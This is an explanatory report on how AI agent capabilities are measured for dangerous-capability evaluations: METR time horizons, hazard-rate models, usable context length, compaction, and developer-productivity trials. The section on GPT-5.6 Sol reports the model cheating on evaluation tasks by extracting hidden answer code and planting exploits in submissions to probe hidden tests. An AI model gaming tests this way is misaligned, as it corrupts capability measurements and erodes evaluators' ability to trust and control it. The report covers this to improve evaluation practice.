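Real projects don't divide into equal steps, so METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Its procedure for estimating a METR time horizon is roughly this:

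1. Collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically.
2. Pay skilled professionals to attempt them, and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Where no reliable times exist, use an estimate.
3. Choose a scaffold for the model on a small set of practice tasks, then run the resulting agent six times on each task in a larger set.
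4. Check the runs for cheating, and check that the agent had a large enough token budget.
5. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and read off the length at which it crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1. The curve predicts success on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study of March 2025, had almost exactly this ratio, with horizons of 59 and 15 minutes.

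The result measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish, though people often misread it as the length of time the agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. A collection of separate small jobs doesn't count as a long task. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

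The human times come from people who are new to the task, such as a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of that person's work. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

Most importantly for dangerous-capability evaluations, horizons differ between fields. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An evaluator worried about biological weapons therefore has to time experts on biological tasks and test the model on the same tasks, rather than compare a horizon measured on software with the time a biologist would need.

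### The latest horizons

METR published new measurements in November 2026, after adding longer tasks. The title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continues with a warning that they "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results, partly from reporting by The Information. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. METR's original study found a doubling time of seven months, or slightly more than a threefold increase per year.

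The 80% horizon is probably much shorter than a week. If a working week is 40 hours and the ratio between the two horizons is still about a quarter, the 80% horizon would be about ten hours. This estimate is rough because the ratio varies between models.

Real work may be harder still. Faisal reports that the author and investor Ramez Naam estimated 80% horizons on real-world tasks from internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He got about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly five and 11 hours respectively. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks.

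The comparison is loose because the companies' tasks differ from METR's in subject as well as messiness. But the gap is large enough that an evaluator should not treat METR's figure as a measure of usable capability in an ordinary workplace. It is closer to a measure of what agents can do on long tasks when someone has specified the goal clearly and supplied a way to check the result. An attacker whose goal is as easy to check as those in METR's tasks, such as getting into a particular server, may be able to use more of that capability than an office worker can.

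### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

Time horizons are given for one or two success rates, but an evaluator may need to know the length of task a model can finish 10% or 99% of the time. That length depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the model fails in the next stretch of a task if it hasn't failed so far.

The simplest possibility is that the hazard rate never changes. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed this as a starting assumption. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treats each minute of human time much as the step formula treats each step. The chance of success then halves with every additional 50% horizon, in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

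*P*(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

An agent that completes one day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time. Horizons at other success rates follow from the same logarithms as before. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to the measured 15. It also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at the same pace, since halving the hazard rate doubles both. Ord read the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents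 were poor at recovering from mistakes.

People's results didn't fit a constant hazard rate. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply about a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at repairing their errors, but Ord pointed out that mixing the results of stronger and weaker people could produce the same effect.

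Gus Hamilton then refitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

*P*(success) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*).

Here λ sets the time scale, and *k* controls how the hazard rate changes. A *k* of 1 gives Ord's constant rate. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the risk rises. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people.

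In February 2026, Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have proved little, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He also noted that newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, while *k* had hardly changed over the years.

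The choice of curve matters more as the required success rate moves further from 50%. The table applies all three curves to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Weibull curve, *k* = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 133 hours | 296 hours | 360 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours |
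| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 24 minutes |

A company that wants dependable work should use the bottom rows, and an evaluator assessing misuse by an attacker who can retry freely should use the top one. If the evaluator assumes a constant hazard rate but either of the other curves is right, the attacker can complete tasks more than twice as long as the evaluator expects.

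### Why one success curve cannot settle it

Hamilton's result doesn't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, because the long and short tasks in METR's data are different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an agent's chance of success on them halves with every eight hours of task length. The other half are hard, and its chance of success on them halves with every hour. The hazard rate is constant within each kind.

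| Task length | Success on easy kind | Success on hard kind | Average success | Apparent failure rate per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 10% |

The apparent failure rate falls from 29% to 10% an hour, even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. The rate falls because the agent rarely succeeds at long tasks that are hard, so its longer successes are almost all on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

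In November 2026, Zhao proved that any METR curve with a β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. In a broader model where tasks differ in difficulty, the same curve could also come from hazard rates that rise during every task. A fitted Weibull *k* is only a lower limit on the true value, so Hamilton's 0.6 is compatible with a true value of 0.6, 1 or 2. Collecting more tasks and measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't determine which is correct.

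Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information, at least within Zhao's model. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed in two runs of a two-hour task as in one run of an equally difficult four-hour task. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in both of two attempts should therefore be half its ordinary 50% horizon. For succeeding in all of four attempts, the length should be a quarter of that horizon.

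In Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, requiring four successes shortened the tasks a model could finish by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 instead of four. In Zhao's model, that corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6, which would mean that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, the opposite of what the single-run curve appeared to show.

The new answer is tentative because the calculation assumes that difficulty is distributed the same way among short and long tasks, and that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps would be alone. Zhao's own experiments, on a simple artificial task, cast doubt on the second assumption, since models did worse on the same first steps when he asked for twice as many steps. This problem is often impossible to detect from data that record only whether a run finally succeeded.

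Recording where each run goes wrong and giving the model the same task at two lengths can help an evaluator tell whether the risk of failure rises late in a task or some tasks are much harder than others. If the risk rises late, a fresh start from a good summary might let the agent finish, and an assisted run could test that. If some tasks are much harder, a fresh start would do little, and the evaluator should find out what the hard ones have in common.

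### Why 99% horizons remain unknown

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the 99% horizon, which is how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 99%. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fitted the data about equally well, with METR's slightly ahead. But the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve was only a twentieth as long as the one from METR's. Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

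METR publishes no 99% figure, partly because of broken tasks. Such a figure would also require many more tasks, all of them very short. Short tasks like these are harder to design, and it is harder to establish how long humans take to do them. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. Even if that is right, knowing the growth rate doesn't help much when the starting 99% horizon could be two minutes or 24 minutes.

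The 80% horizon is also uncertain. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Separating an agent's success on a typical task from its average success over all tasks changed the estimate by about a factor of ten.

Testing a model directly on a specified task avoids having to choose a curve, but it takes about 300 consecutive runs without a failure. This is practical for a ten-minute task but usually not for a week-long one.

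### Why the newest figures are so rough

METR's method worked best when models failed at most tasks longer than an hour, because the collection then included tasks well beyond the horizon and the curve had plenty of data on both sides of it. As models improved, they began to solve nearly every task in the collection.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how uncertain the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few very long tasks and the human times for those were more often guesses. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16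 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

When few tasks determine the result, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed those for older models less.

The November update added much longer tasks, which should help with the shortage. But Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. Hiring several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so adding longer tasks tends to mean relying more on estimates.

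Even measured human times have errors. METR averages only successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if slower people tend to give up. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for real experts, who would know more about the project.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, estimates how much such errors matter. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

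The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same proportion. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the number of months between doublings is unchanged. This doesn't hold if the error is proportionally larger for longer tasks. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have used stronger experts on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time, but couldn't check this without more data.

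An evaluator can therefore trust METR's trend more than any single horizon estimate. But the safety margin is the gap between a model's horizon and the length of a harmful task, so it depends on the horizon itself. If a harmful task would take an expert 20 hours and the model's horizon is between 5 and 66 hours, the evaluator can't tell whether any margin is left.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

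The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR scored its cheating. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

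| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, so it had very little evidence of where success fell below 50%.

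None of the three treatments measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly without the shortcut. Counting it as success gives too high a figure, because copying an answer isn't evidence that the model could have worked it out. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

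In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the cheating is also informative, because a model that gets into hidden test files has shown some skill at getting around restrictions. That skill matters for cybersecurity and for keeping the model under control. Evaluators should report it separately instead of letting it affect the measure of task length. Where they can, they should close the loophole and run the task again. METR adds that the rate of cheating can depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task, so clearer rules might also reduce it.

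### An uneven scale

Counting progress in doublings makes sense only if each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, as METR assumes in fitting its curve. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated from METR's data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. They found that it rises fairly steadily with each doubling, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises.

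Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved slightly could cross most of the flat stretch at once, and its horizon would seem to jump. An evaluator who saw only the horizons might mistake an ordinary improvement, exaggerated by the scale, for the opening of a gate.

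The flat stretch can also distort the comparison between horizons at different success rates. If 5-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard for a model, a small change in its success rate can move its 80% horizon from one length to the other. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons, which allow for the uneven scale, gave better predictions on held-out data. They recommend publishing diagnostic plots with every horizon so that readers can see whether longer tasks are harder for the models, especially as new task collections reach further beyond the lengths METR has studied most.

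## Measuring how much context a model can use

Long tasks tend to involve a lot of material, and a model can process only a limited amount at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English text averages about four tokens for every three words, though each developer splits text differently. The context window has to hold the instructions, the documents, the results from any tools and the model's own output.

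Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all accept up to a million tokens, which is their advertised context window (Qin, Barker and colleagues, *Beyond Context Length*, 2026). Usable context, the amount of material a model can have in view and still do a particular task well, is often much smaller. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the advertised figure as only an input limit, because finding a fact, combining facts and reasoning through several steps can each fail at a different length.

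### Why the limit can be abrupt

Suppose a model has to find a flaw in a 400,000-token program, and the flaw depends on how several passages of code interact. Assume that the passages are scattered at random, and that the model uses everything within its usable context and misses the rest. The table shows the probability that every necessary passage falls within the usable context.

| Usable context | Flaw involves 1 passage | 5 passages | 20 passages |
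|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 25% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 200,000 tokens | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 300,000 tokens | 75% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 380,000 tokens | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 400,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The chance of finding a flaw in one passage rises steadily with usable context, but for a flaw that involves 20 passages it stays below 1% until the model can use more than three-quarters of the program, and then climbs to 100%. A model that can use only 200,000 tokens will almost certainly miss a 20-passage flaw, however good it is at recognising flaws.

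Real models don't have such a clean boundary, but some come close. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) found that the open model Llama 3.1 70B retrieved planted facts 98% of the time from 64,000 tokens of text, but only 38% of the time from 128,000. Several Qwen3 models fell to zero at 128,000, probably because the input plus the space for an answer exceeded their context windows.

### When a model can work around the limit

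Often a model doesn't need all the material in view at once. If the question makes clear what to look for, the model can search for the relevant passages and read only those. If each part yields a short result, the model can read the parts one at a time and note each result. For example, to count the errors in a 400,000-token log, it can read the log in four parts and add up the four counts.

Splitting up the material can work even for tasks that require comparisons. To find two documents that contradict each other, a model can divide the documents into four blocks of 100,000 tokens and read the blocks two at a time, covering every pair in six readings.

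These methods fail when the model can't tell which details will matter until it has seen the rest. A summary of the first block will probably leave out a harmless-looking line of code that becomes dangerous only in combination with lines from the other three. Before treating a task's size as a barrier, an evaluator should therefore check whether someone could split it up.

### Finding one fact

In the oldest kind of test, the model must find a fact hidden in a long text. RULER (2024) used several hidden facts and added some simple tracking tasks. Qin and colleagues note that most models at the time could rarely use more than half of their advertised window. NoLiMa (2025) made the search harder by hiding facts that shared few words with the question. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models from around the same time and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple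 tasks.

Newer models have made much of this work outdated. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated for the strongest models, meaning their scores are too close to the maximum to tell the models apart.

MRCR v2 is a harder test of the same ability. In its eight-needle version, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* listed GPT-5.4 at 36.6% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% at the same lengths. GPT-5.4 already had a window of a million tokens, so most of this gain came from better use of the window.

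### Combining many facts

A high score for finding facts is weak evidence that a model can combine them. Yen and colleagues gave the open model Gemma 4 31B three existing tests at several lengths. In GraphWalks, the model reads a description of a network and must follow its connections. The version of MRCR they used has four similar requests.

| Input length | Planted facts | GraphWalks | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|
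| 8,000 tokens | 100% | 75% | 91% |
| 16,000 tokens | 99.9% | 77% | 74% |
| 32,000 tokens | 99.9% | 77% | 72% |
| 64,000 tokens | 99.6% | 70% | 65% |
| 128,000 tokens | 99% | 43% | 63% |

If a length counts as usable when the model keeps at least 90% of its 8,000-token score, this model's usable context is at least 128,000 tokens for planted facts, 64,000 for GraphWalks and only 8,000 for MRCR. An evaluator who quotes a single figure therefore has to name the task.

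The main part of the study tested 30 models on two other abilities, using 12 new datasets. State tracking means working out the result of a long series of changes, such as where a ball hidden under a cup ends up after many swaps. Pattern learning means using many past examples to predict something new, such as a chess player's next move.

At 8,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were almost equal at state tracking, each about two standard deviations above the average for all models and lengths. At 128,000 tokens, they were 1.3, 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations above that average, respectively. A test with only short inputs would have missed nearly all of the difference between them. Pattern learning also got worse on long inputs, although the additional examples should have made the patterns easier to learn.

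At 512,000 tokens, even these models often did no better than simple guessing on three of the state-tracking tasks. However, Yen and colleagues had told the models not to use code, and an agent could track the cups with a short program. Some open reasoning models hit their output limit while writing down every swap, but raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens didn't help.

Qin and colleagues looked for what makes one long input harder than another of the same length. They assembled 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and measured three properties:

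- Scope is the share of the document that the answer depends on.
- Dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last relevant passages.
- Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of reasoning that leads to the answer.

Scores were lower for longer documents and for documents whose relevant passages were more spread out. Extra length also lowered scores more when those passages were spread out. Within the same source, going from a fairly short document to a fairly long one lowered scores by 2.0 points when dispersion was high and by 1.1 points when it was low.

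Qin and colleagues call the decline on dispersed evidence sharp, but it was only two points. The drop may be small partly because the typical question depended on only 0.66% of its document, so few of the benchmark's tasks need most of the material. Also, none of the four models was among the very strongest.

On harder material, the best models still fail more often than they succeed. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests whether models can combine information from long, fragmented medical records. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra, which is nearly perfect at MRCR, scores 41.7%. The length of the records may not be the obstacle, since the models might also fail if they were given only the relevant pages. An evaluator would have to test them that way to find out.

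### Length and past mistakes

In a long task, the context also fills up with the model's own earlier work, including its mistakes. To separate the effect of those mistakes from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in their running-sum task with artificial ones and chose what share of them were wrong. They then measured how often the model handled turn 100 correctly. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

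Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Past mistakes couldn't explain this drop, so it shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as more errors were planted in the history, because the models imitated the mistakes in their earlier turns.

Larger models overcame only the first problem. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reason before answering largely avoided the second problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may have made these models aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, and that it may also have helped that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context.

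The researchers also looked for the same problem in published records of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, the test of general assistants, and 48% of those on a test of simulated household tasks resembled it. These estimates are rough because whether a step was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

Telling models to check their earlier answers helped some of them at first, but the checking filled up their context and their performance collapsed sooner. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked much better. This approach suits a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but a software project has no equivalent summary of past work.

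Evaluators can use the same method on agents. If an agent fails late in a long run, they can correct the mistakes in its record and let it continue from there. If it now succeeds, the mistakes were the problem, and a longer context window wouldn't have helped.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao found the drop in accuracy on the first steps of longer tasks in four experiments whose main analyses he had fixed in advance. At each step, models had to multiply the previous result by the next number in one list and add the next number in another. If the first result was 3 and the next numbers were 2 and 1, the next result was 7.

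The short task was exactly the first half of the long one. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight attempts at each length, and compared how often the model got all the shared steps right.

| Experiment | Model | Steps in short and long task | Drop in success on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points, at two settings |
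| 3 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| 4 | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of attempts at the short task and 72% of attempts at the long one.

A longer task has longer lists to read and also requires more answers. To separate the two effects, Zhao gave the models long lists but asked for only the first half of the answers. In the third experiment, the longer lists lowered success by 11.5 points. Requiring more answers lowered it by another 1.3, which could easily be chance. The extra sentence telling the model where to stop seems to have raised success by 3.3 points, so the total drop was 9.5. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about 17 points of the 31.5-point drop, and requiring more answers for about 11.

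The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's input, a tiny fraction of any modern context window, so extra material can hurt performance long before a window is nearly full. The models also wrote more when the lists were longer, and Zhao couldn't tell whether they had trouble finding the right entry or lost track of their own working. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents.

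Extra material may be another reason why separate stage scores can overstate a model's success on the whole task.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate fell back to about the level of a short task. In practice, a person or program has to make sure that the intermediate result is right.

### Software that compresses or stores context

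Most long-running agents get this kind of fresh start automatically, through compaction. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes how the agent writes a summary when its context is nearly full, then continues with only the summary and the last few turns in view.

Compaction, which replaces an agent's context with a summary, often loses information the agent needs. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its trial runs. Twelve leading models each summarised the work partway through, and the same agent then continued from each summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best model's summaries.

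Part of that drop may come from how the researchers chose the tasks, because an agent can solve a task three times in a row by luck. If success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, an agent that solved a task three times out of three would have an 80% chance of solving it on a fourth run. Even against that baseline, the average summary would lower the success rate by 23 percentage points.

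Models can easily lose small instructions when they summarise their history. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies side constraints, conditions that apply alongside the main task, such as not changing a certain file. Models kept more of these constraints when they summarised shorter histories. But summarising earlier also means summarising more often, and each summary is another chance to lose a constraint. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the detail has only a 48% chance of surviving seven summaries.

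Newer systems try to avoid these losses. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search its earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. *REMORY* (2026) adds a small trained memory after the summary, so that the model continues more as it would have with the full history. Two open models did consistently better on long agent tasks with this memory, without changes to the models themselves.

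Another approach is to split a document among several agents. *Trained Agentic Context Management* reports on a small open model trained to do this. It did worse than GPT-5.4 on short documents but matched it on those longer than 40,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 had a window of a million tokens and read each document whole, but its performance had begun to decline on these longer documents. The small model had extra training, so its results aren't due to the software alone.

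Better software around a model can therefore lift a limit on context without a new model. Anyone who can use the model can add that software, even long after the developer has tested it. If a model failed a dangerous-capability evaluation because it lost track of the material, the result holds only for the scaffolding software that the evaluator used.

### A protocol for finding the breaking point

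To measure usable context for a particular task, an evaluator should hold the required skill fixed and change only the amount of material:

1. Write questions that the model can't answer without the material, and discard any that it gets right from memory.
2. Give the model only the passages it needs. This is an assisted run that measures the skill by itself. If the model fails here, context isn't what is holding it back.
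3. Add irrelevant but realistic text, doubling the total each time. Keep the questions and the necessary passages the same, and leave enough room for the answer.
4. Run every question several times at every length.
5. Report the longest input at which the model keeps at least 90% of its score from step 2.
6. Repeat the test with the best available tools for search, notes and compaction.

*UNREAL* (2026) uses a similar design for inputs of 8,000 to 100 million tokens. It also keeps each necessary passage at the same relative position, so a passage a third of the way through the short version is a third of the way through the long one. Otherwise, an effect of position could be mistaken for an effect of length.

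Adding irrelevant text tests only how well a model copes with distraction. If the real task depends on most of its material, the evaluator should run a second series of tests that adds passages the model needs to use, keeping the work on each passage equally easy.

Here are some invented results for a harmful task whose material comes to 400,000 tokens.

| Total material | Model alone | Model with search and notes |
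|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens (necessary passages only) | 90% | 89% |
| 100,000 tokens | 89% | 88% |
| 200,000 tokens | 84% | 86% |
| 400,000 tokens | 22% | 70% |

The model has the skill, since it succeeds 90% of the time when given only the necessary passages. By itself it can use 200,000 tokens, so the margin before it can handle the full task appears to be one doubling. But with search and notes it already succeeds at the full task 70% of the time, so an actor who can tolerate some failures doesn't need to wait for a model with a larger usable context.

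## Checking real cases: coding, freelance work, cyber tests, driving and AI research

It is easy to claim afterwards that a gate opened, because the story fits almost any sudden improvement in AI. A real case of gating should pass four checks:

1. Evaluators could measure the skill before anyone could use it.
2. Someone measured a limit, separately from the skill, and found that it had lifted.
3. The skill became useful soon afterwards, within one or two model releases.
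4. Rival explanations fall short. New training may have taught the skill, or a lower price or publicity may have attracted users. Users may also have been slow to adopt something that already worked.

A case that fails the first check is probably a newly learned skill. One that passes the first two but fails the third may have a second gate. The five cases below can't show how common gating is, because people remember abilities that arrived suddenly better than those that improved gradually.

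### Coding

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Sixteen open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

The models of the time could already write much of the code, and tests could measure at least part of this skill before their code was ready to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. METR had read the task descriptions and was confident that they contained everything the agent needed. The agent's code passed human-written tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge, often because the agent had left out tests or documentation.

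METR's 50% time horizon rose fivefold in the nine months between Anthropic's releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November. METR's original trend predicted an increase of about 2.4 times. But the limit is harder to isolate here because a model that writes better code also finishes longer tasks, so a time horizon reflects both the skill and the limit.

Around the release of Opus 4.5, many programmers reported that agents had become reliable enough for everyday work. METR was then running a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and it published the results in February (METR, 2026).

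| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The returning developers seem to have gone from a clear loss to a clear gain, but both of the later intervals include zero effect. The trial also began three months before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, so its averages include work with older models and can't show whether that release caused the apparent change.

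The bigger problem was that developers had started to avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose 100 tasks would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 20%. If developers hold back 30 of those 40 tasks from the trial, the measured saving falls to about 7%.

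The measurements also had other problems. Some developers ran several agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, raises the estimated overall speedup from 6% to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large speedups.

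METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that recent models "cause material acceleration". The interviews and surveys support this claim better than the trial's numbers do.

METR has since tried a design that avoids the selection problem, because every participant gets AI and does the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study is good evidence that newer models are more useful, but it covers one task and has no group without AI.

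Usage figures support the same conclusion. In its February update, METR noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was writing about 4% of all commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. Revenue growth has also accelerated. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

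The revenue figures are weaker evidence than they look, because total growth can accelerate without any company growing faster. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. If those rates never changed, combined growth would still rise from about fourfold when Anthropic had a tenth of the combined revenue to almost sevenfold when it had half.

Gating is not the only possible explanation for the gains in coding as a whole. AI companies were training their models heavily on programming, so the skill itself was improving. Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds when it released Opus 4.5, and it kept improving the software around them. A good test would be to put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a late-2025 scaffold, have a person fix its missing tests and formatting, and see how much of the gap to Opus 4.5 disappears. The older model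 was gated if most of the gap disappears, but training made the difference if it still writes the wrong code.

### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index gives agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. People judge whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

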